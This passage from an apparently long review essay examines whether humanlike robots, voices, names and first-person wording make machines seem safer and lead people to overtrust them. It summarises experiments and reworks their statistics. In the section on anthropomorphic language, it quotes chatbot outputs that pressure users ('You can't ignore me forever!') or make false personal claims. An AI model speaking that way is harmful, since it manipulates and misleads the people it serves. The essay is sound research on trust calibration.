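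Wagner also cites another team's test of a physical robot, which persuaded only about 12% of evacuees. But compliance was very high in physical experiments by Wagner and his co-authors. For *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), they set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot towards a distant, less familiar exit. People may be more willing to follow a robot under the pressure of a real alarm. They may also assume that a university would not let its robot lead them into danger.

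The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes Robinette and colleagues' conclusion from the first experiment that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or show clearly when they are malfunctioning. Wagner, a co-author, later advised designers to make evacuation robots look like authority figures, with emergency lights and forceful gestures. He also insists that nobody should deploy one without showing that it will do no harm. That condition matters because people would be just as likely to obey a robot with these features when it was wrong.

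### Odd requests and a locked door

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) at the University of Hertfordshire tested obedience in a more ordinary setting. Each of 40 participants arrived at a house to have lunch with a friend, found that the friend was out, and interacted with the friend's mobile household robot. The robot worked smoothly for some participants, but for the others it carried out a selection incorrectly and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

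The robot then made four strange requests. It asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in to the friend's account with a password it supplied. Participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness did depend on whether they could undo the action. In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues report that most participants in both groups followed the unusual requests.

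Participants in this experiment noticed the robot's faults and lowered their ratings, but went along with it anyway. This is a gap between judgement and behaviour, not masking, because the robot had not hidden its unreliability from them. When Salem and colleagues asked why they complied, 26 of the 40 said more or less that they had simply followed instructions, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher. They may have been obeying the researcher, in which case a loudspeaker might have got the same result. Salem and colleagues could not test this because they varied the robot's competence but not its appearance.

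Booth and colleagues avoided part of this problem by approaching people who did not know they were in a study. They parked a robot outside secure student dormitories at Harvard, where it asked passers-by, "Would you let me in?" The robot was a Turtlebot, a small wheeled platform with no face or limbs. It had a synthesised male voice and might answer a question by saying its name was Gaia. A hidden operator drove it and chose its replies. In one version, the robot carried a box of cookies from an invented delivery company, Robot Grub, and added that it was making a delivery. For comparison, the plain robot also asked to be let out. The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people.

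| Robot at the door | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people on their own refused the plain robot, even though it had a voice and a name, but most agreed when it had a box of cookies and a plausible job. Being with friends had a similar effect. Neither change made the robot more humanlike, so they are good evidence that apparent legitimacy can produce compliance without a humanlike body. The voice might still have helped, since Booth and colleagues did not test a silent robot with a written note.

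People also hold doors open for other people. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. If anything, the students were more suspicious of a plain robot than the airport staff had been of a stranger.

The oddest result is that people helped the robot in 13 of the 15 trials in which somebody mentioned that it might be a bomb. In the remaining trials people helped about half the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The interview questions may also explain part of the difference. Booth and colleagues asked helpers what concerns they had had and refusers why they had refused, and the first question seems more likely to bring up bombs.

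Even so, some people apparently thought of the danger and opened the door. They may have considered a bomb possible but very unlikely, or expected a security guard to deal with it. One woman admitted she let the delivery robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, but a person can hold a door open out of curiosity or politeness without believing the robot is safe. Letting the robot in was still a security breach, because it carried a camera and nobody had checked who was controlling it.

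### Experiments that changed the robot's form

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a humanlike body makes people follow bad advice. In a simulated drone mission, participants had to kill enemies and spare civilians. The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, so they would take the task seriously.

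In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one photograph again without its symbol, and said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible but able to process such images. It could not see them, and it disagreed in half the rounds whether or not the participant was right.

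The first experiment used RoboThespian, a 1.75-metre humanoid with an expressive projected face. About half of the 135 students sat near the real robot, and the rest saw a life-size projection of it. When the robot disagreed with them, students changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to how often they changed their answers.

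The 58.3% includes cases in which the first answer was wrong and changing it was an improvement. To estimate how often people abandoned a correct answer, let *c* be the share of all disagreements in which they did so, and *w* the share in which they corrected a mistake. Then

*c* + *w* = 0.583 and *c* − *w* = 0.721 − 0.538 = 0.183,

which gives *c* = 0.383. Dividing by 0.721 suggests that people gave up about 53% of their correct first answers. This assumes that they started out equally accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed. The same sum for the second experiment gives 70%, but it also implies that people clung to wrong answers more than to right ones. That contradicts the paper's own analysis, so the second figure is not reliable.

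In the second experiment, 423 people did the task online with one of three robots. The first was an animated RoboThespian. The second was a motionless machine with cameras that spoke the same remarks in the same voice. The third looked like the second and spoke during the introduction, but then gave its verdicts only as text.

| Robot | Changed their identification when it disagreed | Felt safety (1 to 5) |
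|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that talked and gestured | 67.9% | 4.22 |
| Machine that talked | 68.9% | 4.24 |
| Machine that gave text verdicts | 65.1% | 4.47 |

Holbrook and colleagues found that removing the robot's humanlike body did not reduce compliance. Removing the conversation as well reduced it by about three or four percentage points, a small but statistically significant effect. When a plain machine in a text box disagreed with people at random, they still changed their minds nearly two-thirds of the time.

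People also felt slightly less safe with the humanoid than with the text-only machine. Holbrook and colleagues, who measured this with the Godspeed safety scale minus its confusing third item, suggest that the humanoid may have unsettled people by showing its disagreement in its face and posture. In the usual account of masking, reassurance leads to compliance, but that cannot explain why people here followed the humanoid a little more while feeling slightly less safe with it.

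People more likely followed the robot because they thought it was good at the task. In both experiments, those who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. Participants in the second experiment rated the robots' ability at this task well above their own, and did not rate the humanoid as significantly more intelligent than the others. A humanlike body might matter more for a task such as judging someone's intentions, where a face suggests relevant skills, than for recognising photographs, which a box with cameras already looks well suited to do.

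Participants also had little chance of finding out that the advice was random. Suppose a person is right with probability *a* and the robot, independently, with probability *q*. They disagree with probability

*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*.

If this equals one half and *a* is better than chance, *q* must be exactly one half. So, given enough rounds, a person who trusted their own ability could have worked out that the robot was guessing. But a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student in about four rounds out of 12, and the random robot disagreed in six. Nobody could reliably tell the two apart in one session, particularly without being told any of the right answers. People's mistake was to assume at the start that the robot was competent, and they made it with all three designs.

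Another experiment separated human likeness from authority by giving different robots the same job. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) had people practise finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images under a coach. When they wanted to stop, the coach urged them to continue, using prompts from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The coach was either a human, the small humanoid robot Nao or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner with a webcam on top. On a 100-point index of humanlike appearance, the Nao scores about 46 and the Roomba was estimated at 0.37.

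People obeyed the robots for up to 11 minutes, though less than they obeyed the human. Human likeness had only weak effects. A second study replicated these findings with an additional robot and participants from a strict chain-of-command culture. The first study had only 20 people for each kind of coach, so it could reliably detect only a large difference, of about *d* = 0.9, and can't rule out a moderate advantage for the Nao. It does show that a vacuum cleaner can get people to carry on with a tedious task if an experimenter has made it the coach.

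### Trust after successes and failures

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but an owner may live with a robot for years. Ullrich and colleagues studied how overtrust grows when a machine keeps working. They asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari holiday during which a robot at home fed their cat. Each day they could go on an exciting safari trip, where they couldn't phone home, or make a dull drive to a village to check that the cat had eaten. In the fourth week the robot failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant had gone on safari on those days.

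Trust rose quickly as the robot kept succeeding, and people checked it less and less. A demonstration of the robot's skills or reports from other users had little lasting influence by comparison. Some of this trust is reasonable, because a record of success is evidence of reliability, but the evidence is weaker than it feels. After 21 daily successes in a row, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 13% a day, because a robot with that failure rate would get through three weeks without failing about one time in 20. Someone who has stopped checking also won't notice when the robot begins to fail.

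This process does not require a humanlike machine. Ullrich and colleagues compare it to Tesla drivers taking their hands off the wheel because nothing had gone wrong so far. Human likeness might matter more after the first failure, when people have a reason to reconsider their opinion of the machine.

In *Almost Human*, Ewart de Visser and colleagues (2016) gave participants advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and gradually made the advice less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike agents fell more slowly, which they called trust resilience. The difference was greater when people were more uncertain.

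Trust resilience could produce masking that an experiment on first impressions would miss. Suppose that a machine causes 2 harmful events per 1,000 uses and its owner knows this. A fault then raises the figure to 10. Each week the owner's estimate moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the truth, so after *n* weeks the owner underestimates the risk by

8(1 − *k*)ⁿ.

If *k*, the speed at which people learn, is 0.4 for a plain machine and 0.2 for a humanlike one (both invented values), their owners underestimate the risk after three weeks by about 1.7 and 4.1 events per 1,000 uses, respectively. Both owners were exactly right on the first day. The underestimates over all the weeks add up to 8/*k*, so halving *k* doubles people's total exposure to a risk they don't recognise.

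Learning more slowly from a robot's mistakes can also be useful. If a good robot fails once because someone left a shoe in its path, an owner who forgives it will have a more accurate view of it than one who throws it out. But when a failure is a sign of more to come, continued trust in the robot hides a risk.

Later evidence for the effect is mixed. In the Kulms and Kopp experiment described earlier, reliance depended mainly on the quality of the advice. The experiment was not a direct replication, but it suggests that people may notice bad advice from a humanlike source if they can judge it. The drone experiments don't settle the question either, because Holbrook and colleagues never told participants when the robot was wrong.

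Behaviour after an error may also matter more than appearance. De Visser and colleagues found that the differences between their agents largely disappeared once the agents tried to repair trust in humanlike ways. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of a robot that made an obvious mistake and then reacted with humanlike expressions and speech. People trusted it more than a neutral version that had made no mistake, apparently because its reaction suggested that it understood what had happened. In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem and colleagues recall that occasional wrong gestures made a humanoid seem more human and more likeable, even though they made it less predictable.

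There are probably limits to this forgiveness. *A matter of consequences* studied errors of differing severity with 154 people who responded to an interactive story about a robot, and with six who met a real one repeatedly over three weeks. Severe errors and early ones damaged trust most. An owner may therefore keep trusting a robot that spills a drink and apologises, but will not trust one that drops a child. To prevent an accident that serious, the owner needs to treat the spilled drink as a warning.

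## Voices, names and first-person language

In the drone experiment, people followed the robot just as often without its humanlike body, but slightly less often when its verdicts came as text instead of speech. Most people now also encounter humanlike design in conversation. Ball (2026) observes in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that most AI models write informally in the first person and that companies engineer synthetic voices to sound human. Developers can change a chatbot's voice, name or use of "I" separately, so it matters which of these makes a machine seem safer or more reliable. The evidence is strongest for voice, though the measured effects of voice are mostly small.

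### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. The rest had the same self-driving car, but it was called Iris and presented as female, and its recorded human voice gave the explanations. The recordings followed the experimenter's script, so the two self-driving groups received much the same information.

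After a six-minute drive, participants rated how much they trusted the car and how safe they would feel if they owned one. On a second drive, another car pulled out and hit every participant except one, who was driving the ordinary car. The researchers measured how much each driver's heart rate rose, and 42 students watched videos of the drivers and judged how startled they looked.

People in Iris stayed calmer than people in the plain self-driving car (*d* = 0.68). They also showed more trust on a measure that combined this calmness with the questionnaire answers (*d* = 0.48). But the questionnaire answers alone did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.14). That difference is about *d* = 0.3 when calculated in the same way as the paper's other effects, and a study with roughly 33 people per group could easily miss an effect of that size. Waytz and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion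 that Iris's drivers reported more trust.

Calmness in a crash is a debatable measure of trust, because a pleasant voice could soothe someone who doubts that the car drives well. The two signs of calmness were also only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.28). The simulated car drove equally well in both groups, so a fall in perceived risk would have met the masking condition. But answers to the questions about safety and trust, the closest measure of perceived risk, did not clearly change. Iris's drivers didn't look away from the road more either, and both groups did so less than 3% of the time.

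They also blamed the car less for the crash (*d* = 0.44), which was reasonable because the other driver had caused it. The experiment did not test whether people would also excuse Iris for its own mistakes. Excusing Iris for those would be more worrying, because people would then be slower to learn that it was unreliable.

The study gave Iris a name, gender and voice all at once, so nobody can tell which of them had an effect. The study, which General Motors partly funded, presents such features as a way to overcome people's reluctance to use good technology. The same features would presumably also make people more willing to use an unsafe car.

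### Voice without the body

In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) varied voice and body independently. They made eight versions of a three-minute video in which a woman plans a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth. It had one of four voices: an old-fashioned computer voice, a newer AI-generated voice, a real man's voice, or the same man's voice edited to sound robotic. Otto followed the same script and succeeded in every version. About 100 people watched each one.

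Thirty-two viewers complained that the edited voice was unclear, weird or unpleasant, so the main analysis leaves it out. Among the other three voices, neither voice nor body significantly changed how much people trusted Otto, although the effect of voice was very close to significant on questions about Otto's reliability and usefulness (*p* = 0.051). Voice did affect how safe people felt, but body did not. People felt safer with the AI-generated voice than with the older computer voice, and no safer with a real human voice than with the AI-generated one.

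This is almost the reverse of the robot meta-analysis, in which humanlike design clearly raised trust but had an uncertain effect on perceived safety. One explanation is that viewers had just watched Otto do its job without a mistake. Trust was high in every version, typically 5 or 6 out of 7, which left little room for a nicer voice to raise it. Appearance seems to matter less when people have better evidence of what a machine can do, as when they compared humanoids with familiar devices such as stairlifts.

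The safety result may have more to do with pleasantness than with human likeness. Haresamudram and colleagues measured safety with the Godspeed questions about feeling anxious or calm, and a harsh voice could make someone tense without making them expect Otto to book the wrong flight. The voice that felt least safe was the edited recording of a human.

Viewers also rated the speaker as slightly more humanlike than the robot. A face and body evidently do not always make a machine seem more human, perhaps because a good voice sounds odd coming from a stiff metal face.

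Voice might matter more once a machine starts to fail. Haresamudram and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted a silent robot less after it failed but considered a talking robot just as trustworthy as before. De Visser found similar trust resilience with humanlike advisers. Otto never failed, so the newer experiment could not show whether its voice would have preserved people's trust after a failure.

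### Feeling safe enough to shop

Giving a voice assistant an address and credit card number involves a different kind of safety. In *The effect of anthropomorphism of virtual voice assistants on perceived safety*, Calahorra-Candao and Martín de Hoyos surveyed people in Spain in 2022. Participants heard Alexa, Google Home or Siri read product reviews, without knowing which assistant it was. They then rated how human and friendly it seemed and how safe they felt with it, and said whether they would use it for shopping.

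People who found the voice more human tended to feel safer (*r* = 0.50), and those who felt safer were more willing to shop by voice (*r* = 0.73). In AIhub's *Navigating the new era of commerce*, the same researchers say that a humanlike voice makes the assistant feel like a social presence, which makes it seem friendly, and that this friendliness makes people feel safe.

The correlations are roughly what such a chain would produce. If each step affected only the next, the correlation between a human voice and felt safety would be the product of the three links:

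0.843 × 0.766 × 0.663 ≈ 0.43.

The observed 0.50 is a little higher. But all the ratings came from one questionnaire, so it may simply be that people who like voice assistants give them high marks for everything. The researchers did not compare a natural voice with a plainly robotic one, so they did not test whether changing the voice makes people feel safer.

If a humanlike voice makes shoppers feel that their card details are safer, this would be a clear case of masking, because the voice has no effect on how securely a company stores those details. The AIhub article suggests that online shops use these findings to encourage voice shopping, but it warns that more humanlike assistants raise questions about privacy.

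### Synthetic voices that pass as human

Most of the voices in these studies were recognisably artificial or belonged to real people, but newer synthetic voices are harder to classify. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested voices from ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator. Some were clones, each made from about four minutes of a particular person's speech. Others were generic voices that matched a chosen age, gender and accent without copying anybody. British listeners heard them mixed with recordings of real people.

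| Synthetic voices in the experiment | Share of synthetic voices that listeners called human | Share of real voices that listeners called human |
|---|---|---|
| Generic only | 41% | 81% |
| Clones only | 58% | 62% |
| Both kinds | Generic 39%, clones 70% | 72% |

Listeners were at or barely above chance at telling voice clones from real voices. The clones also made them doubt the real voices. Listeners judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81% of the time when they heard them alongside generic voices, but only 62% when they heard them alongside clones.

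In the first two experiments, before anyone mentioned AI, listeners rated how trustworthy each voice sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. The generic synthetic voices averaged 57.9 and the human voices 53.8. The difference is small, but it is evidence against the idea that sounding human makes a voice trustworthy, because the generic voices sounded less human. They may have rated higher because they sounded more polished. Companies use generic voices of this kind to narrate audiobooks and advertisements, while the real speakers were reading sentences for a research database. Clones did not differ significantly from real voices in trustworthiness.

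Earlier studies generally found that people rated synthetic voices less favourably than human ones. An awkward voice may once have been an unintended warning that a machine was speaking, and Lavan and colleagues' results suggest that this warning is disappearing. However, their listeners heard only short sentences about rainbows and did not have to rely on what was said.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) makes the stronger claim that risk jumps suddenly when a system moves from text to voice. According to the paper, synthetic speech seems more like a person than text does, even to people who know it is artificial. It cites a 2025 experiment by Voorveld and co-authors in which spoken replies were more persuasive than the same replies in writing. It also cites evidence that voice conversations contain more emotional cues, which matters for loneliness and attachment as well as trust. But the best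 direct comparison of speech and text found only a small difference in how accurate people thought the information was.

### "I" versus "the system"

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the effects of speech and first-person wording on 2,165 American adults. Participants clicked a button to ask an imitation chatbot 20 prepared questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Half the participants only read the answers, and half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Within each half, the answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise identical.

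After each answer, people rated its accuracy, judged how risky it would be if the answer were wrong, and said whether they would check it with another source. At the end they rated the system as a whole.

| Rating | Effect of adding speech | Effect of "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the system seemed | Higher | None found |
| Accuracy of the answers | Higher | Higher for medication, lower for careers |
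| Risk if the answer were wrong | None found | Lower for medication, higher for careers |
| Intention to check elsewhere | No overall effect | No overall effect |
| Trustworthiness of the system | None found | None found |

The effect of speech on accuracy ratings was modest. In the usual form of the statistical model that the researchers used, the chance that a typical participant calls an answer "completely accurate" is

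1 / (1 + e^(0.6 − *x*)),

where *x* is 0.1 with speech and −0.1 without it. That gives 38% with speech and 33% without. For answers about medication, the same calculation suggests that "I" raised the chance by only about two percentage points.

The result for speech is also less certain than the paper's *p*-values imply. Some people rate more generously than others, which limits how precisely any study can compare two groups. The model expresses an effect as half the gap between groups. With 2,165 people and the reported variation between raters, the effect's standard error should be at least √(2.44/2,165), or about 0.034, but the paper reports 0.004. The same calculation closely matches the paper's standard errors for the questions about risk and checking, so something probably went wrong in fitting the accuracy model.

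With the larger standard error, the effect of speech is about three standard errors from zero instead of the reported 23, which is still unlikely to be chance. The effects of "I" on accuracy seem less certain. Each is roughly two standard errors from zero, and they come from several comparisons, any of which could have shown an effect by chance. The effects of "I" on perceived risk do not have this problem and are somewhat better supported, but they are just as small.

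The table does not establish that a voice leaves perceived risk unchanged. The researchers asked, "how risky would it be if the system got this information wrong?", which measures only how bad people think an error would be. There is no obvious reason for a pleasant voice to make a wrong dose of medicine seem less harmful. Perceived risk also depends on how likely an error seems, which the accuracy question measures better. Speech made people slightly more confident in identically worded answers, so it does appear to mask a risk, though not by much.

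The answer about peanut oil shows the risk. It described the oil as typically safe for people with a peanut allergy because it is highly refined, but left out that unrefined peanut oil can cause a reaction. Listeners might be a little less careful if they found this answer slightly more convincing. However, participants who heard the voice were just as likely to say they would check an answer elsewhere, so believing the answers more may not have changed their behaviour.

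Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, reported the same pattern among 1,530 adults. Speech made the system seem more humanlike and more accurate, and "I" again had no overall effect. Members of Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, found the system less humanlike and less accurate than older people did, but speech affected all four generations similarly. The two papers share several researchers and a design, so they are not fully independent evidence.

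Other researchers have repeated the narrow result for "I" in broader terms. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a framework for chatbot designers, cites the first experiment among its evidence that first-person pronouns and emotive language make a chatbot's output seem more credible and less risky. The experiment did not test emotive language, and "I" had the opposite effect for careers. Cohn and colleagues themselves suggest that designers consider alternatives to "I". Their results better support their other recommendation, to use a voice only when the model is likely to be right.

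Designers can avoid the first person. In its Siri guidelines, Apple told developers not to use personal pronouns, a rule that modern chatbots no longer follow. But "I" may have had little effect in this experiment because it appeared only in a short introduction that participants saw 20 times and could easily ignore. The experiment provides little evidence about other uses of the first person, such as a chatbot writing "I was worried about you."

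### Expressions beyond "I"

In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account of how text can seem human. They gathered 395 outputs from 50 sources, mostly news articles and social media posts that described a chatbot as humanlike or harmful, and kept adding examples until they found no new kinds of expression. The 19 kinds they identified include expressions of vulnerability, which suggest that a system can be emotionally hurt, and of identity, in which it compares itself with humans.

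Their examples show how little depends on the pronoun:

| System | Wording | A natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Chat | "Please don't hate me." | It can be hurt |
| Inflection's Pi | "It's part of being human." | It has human experiences |
| Meta AI | An air conditioner "that I never ended up using" | It has a home and a past |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 | "takes a digital deep breath" | It has something like a body |
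| Luka's Replika | "You can't ignore me forever!" | The user owes it attention |
| Microsoft's Bing Chat | "Why are you so stubborn?" | It is losing patience |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | "Oh, for crying out loud." | It is exasperated |

A developer could remove the first person from every answer and still have a chatbot that sounded hurt or impatient. A chatbot can also seem human while denying that it is a person. Meta AI, for example, once described itself as "just an AI" in a sentence that began with "Haha".

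These expressions also raise different concerns. The claim about the air conditioner is false and could mislead someone who wanted to buy one. Replika's complaint pressures the user to come back. When Bing Chat couldn't answer a question, it apologised with "That's on me", which resembles the humanlike apologies that helped advisers regain trust after mistakes in de Visser's experiment. It makes little sense to assume that all these expressions make a chatbot seem safer, and some would alarm most people.

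DeVrio and colleagues deliberately leave open how each expression relates to harm. Because they looked for outputs that people had already found humanlike or harmful, their collection shows the variety of such language but not how common it is. Many examples come from early versions of Bing Chat, whose strange outbursts attracted a lot of press coverage.

They also point out that all language is fundamentally human, which makes it hard to define a neutral style for machines. "Sorry" can express remorse or just be a polite way to begin a refusal. Rules about what sounds human can also insult people who don't sound that way, such as those who rarely express emotion or who speak through a synthesiser.

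In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 conversations with language models. Warmth and cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what someone else thinks or feels, predicted both how human a model seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not human likeness. This suggests that people can trust a chatbot more because it seems competent, without seeing it as more human. An experiment that makes a chatbot both warmer and more capable therefore can't show which change affected trust.

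### Human names and names that claim an ability

Researchers have seldom tested the effect of a human name alone. The name Iris was always paired with a voice, and Otto kept the same name in all eight videos. In one experiment with automated financial advice, giving the adviser a human name made no difference.

How people see a machine can also affect what they call it. Cohn and colleagues describe a study of customer reviews of Amazon's Echo speaker. Reviewers who treated the device as a friend or family member were more likely to write "Alexa" or "she", while others more often wrote "Echo" or "it". The name may have encouraged this closeness, but people who already felt close to the device may have preferred the name.

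The role a company gives its product could matter more. The title of a 2025 paper states its main finding: *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. A company can describe a model as a companion without giving it a human name. The finding doesn't show whether people then think the model is safer, since someone can believe that a companion has feelings and still doubt its medical advice.

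Tesla's "Autopilot" is a different sort of name because it implies something about what the car can do. The system controls steering and speed but needs constant supervision. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, published a survey that gave about 2,000 drivers only the names of five driver-assistance systems. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". No more than 33% thought so for any of the others, even though one of them, General Motors' Super Cruise, was designed for hands-free driving.

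This is better evidence of masking than anything known about human names, because respondents were asked about a specific, dangerous action. Some had probably heard of Tesla's system before, so the name may not explain the whole difference. But "Autopilot" is not a humanlike name, so its effect should not count as evidence that humanlike design hides risks.

A Munich court ruled in 2020 that Tesla's advertising for Autopilot was misleading. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration warned that the name could lead drivers to overestimate the system and trust it too much, though it did not order Tesla to drop the name. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name in marketing was deceptive, and gave the company time to correct this before any suspension of its licence to sell cars.

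These authorities could compare the name with what the car does. They would find "Iris" harder to judge, because it may make a driver more relaxed but implies nothing that anyone could prove false. Job titles fall between the two. Calling a chatbot a nurse or a therapist gives it a humanlike role and also implies training, so if people trust it more, either the role or the implied training might be the reason. Comparing "nurse" with an equally expert but impersonal name, such as "symptom checker", would help to separate the two effects.

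### The average effect in text chatbots

The largest summary of this research covers chatbots that communicate only in writing. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) combined 142 papers, with 41,642 participants, on experiments that varied how humanlike a chatbot was. The average effect was *g* = 0.36 (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44). By the same conversion as for robots, a user of the more humanlike chatbot would respond more favourably than a user of the plainer one about 60% of the time, compared with 64% for robots.

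This average combines attitudes, perceptions, emotions, rapport, trust and behaviour, so it would include both finding a chatbot charming and following its advice. The 0.36 figure therefore does not show how much humanlike cues increase trust or reliance, let alone how much they reduce perceived risk. Klein also analysed each type of outcome separately and found that the benefits varied in size and depended on circumstances.

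Publication bias could inflate the average as well. The 800 effects came from 199 datasets with an average of about 209 people each. In a study of that size with two equal groups, an effect has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant. Suppose that the true effect were 0.20 everywhere and that only significant positive results ever came to light. The published studies would then average

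0.20 + 0.138 × 1.15 ≈ 0.36,

where 0.138 is the standard error of one such study and 1.15 reflects the loss of the weaker results. This is a worst case, and Klein reduced the problem by searching for unpublished research too. But it shows that an average of 0.36 from more than 40,000 people is compatible with a true effect little more than half as large.

Even 0.20 would be larger than the effect of speech on perceived accuracy in Cohn and colleagues' experiment, which was roughly 0.1 on the same scale. The comparison is loose because Klein's chatbots did not speak, but it would make sense if humanlike cues changed how people feel about a chatbot more easily than whether they believe it.

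## How seeming human becomes seeming safe

The masking argument works only if humanlike cues make a chatbot seem less dangerous. The usual explanation is that a friendly manner makes the chatbot seem human, so people trust it and worry less about acting on its answers. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) makes a strong version of this argument, in which conversational form itself produces trust and "can mask uncertainty, errors, and misalignment".

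Experiments provide good evidence that designers can make a chatbot seem somewhat more human, but weaker evidence that this makes it seem safer. Two large experiments found no clear overall effect on trust. In the one that also measured perceived risk, people who found the chatbot more human thought its advice was slightly riskier.

### Liking an adviser and believing it

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) traces the distinction between cognitive and affective trust to work by McAllister in 1995. The distinction matters here because someone who thinks a financial adviser is kind may still doubt the advice. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes between asking whether a chatbot's answer is accurate and asking whether the chatbot seems attentive as a partner.

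Affective trust can rise without a similar rise in cognitive trust. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) reports an experiment in which drivers used either a voice assistant with prewritten lines or one based on ChatGPT that could talk freely. Affective trust was much higher for the ChatGPT version (3.77, against 2.63 for the scripted one). Cognitive trust was almost the same for both (4.82 against 4.64), and that difference could easily be due to chance.

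Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found a similar split among 270 Reddit users who judged an AI assistant displayed beside a post. People who considered the assistant more intelligent also rated it as more able, more principled and more concerned for their interests. Among people who considered it equally intelligent, those who found it more humanlike still rated it as more concerned for their interests, but did not reliably rate it as more able or principled. The study did not vary how humanlike the assistant was, so these findings are correlations between people's opinions.

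### A financial adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, examined human likeness, both kinds of trust and perceived risk together. Each of their 1,256 participants, more than 90% of them American, asked an imitation financial adviser how to invest some savings and received a specific recommendation. The adviser had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and either a friendly, chatty style or a distant, procedural one. Each participant saw one of the eight possible combinations.

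Participants then rated the adviser on seven-point scales. The chatty style raised ratings of how human it seemed by 0.29 points (*d* = 0.18). The photo added 0.20 points (*d* = 0.13), a borderline result, and the name added 0.01. With all three cues, the adviser scored 0.57 points higher than with none.

The differences between the eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human the adviser seemed. The rest came from differences between participants and noise in the ratings.

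None of the designs significantly changed either kind of trust. This counts against the masking argument, but not by much, because the experiment was too small to detect the effect that its own data would predict. In the ratings, each extra point of human likeness went with 0.218 points more cognitive trust. If that relationship were causal, the chatty style would raise cognitive trust by

0.290 × 0.218 ≈ 0.063 points,

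or about 0.07 standard deviations. Comparing two groups of about 628 people gives a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.16 standard deviations.

Reani and colleagues analysed how participants' ratings of human likeness, trust and risk were related. They did not report whether the designs changed perceived risk, a comparison that would have been the most direct test of masking.

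### Lower risk through trust, higher risk overall

Their method, mediation analysis, splits the association between two things into a part that runs through a third thing and a part that does not. Let *H* be how human the adviser seems, *T* cognitive trust and *R* the perceived risk of following the recommendation. Leaving out constants and background variables such as age, the analysis fits two equations:

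*T* = *aH*

*R* = *bT* + *c*′*H*

The indirect path, through trust, is *a* × *b*. The direct path, *c*′, is whatever association remains between human likeness and risk among people with equal cognitive trust. Adding the two gives the total association. With the paper's figures, this is

0.218 × (−0.320) + 0.154 ≈ −0.070 + 0.154 = +0.084.

Suppose Ann finds David one point more human than Ben does. On average, someone like Ann also trusts David's competence a little more, which is associated with seeing 0.070 points less risk. But among people who trust his competence equally, those who find him one point more human see 0.154 points more risk. Overall, Ann would see the investment as 0.084 points riskier than Ben would.

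The data therefore show the path that the masking argument relies on, in which humanlike design is associated with lower perceived risk through trust. Overall, though, humanlike design is associated with higher perceived risk. This total association is small but statistically significant, even after adjusting for how much people say they know about finance. A headline that humanlike design "reduces perceived risk through trust" would describe only the −0.070 for the trust path.

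The result is similar when the analysis includes affective trust as well:

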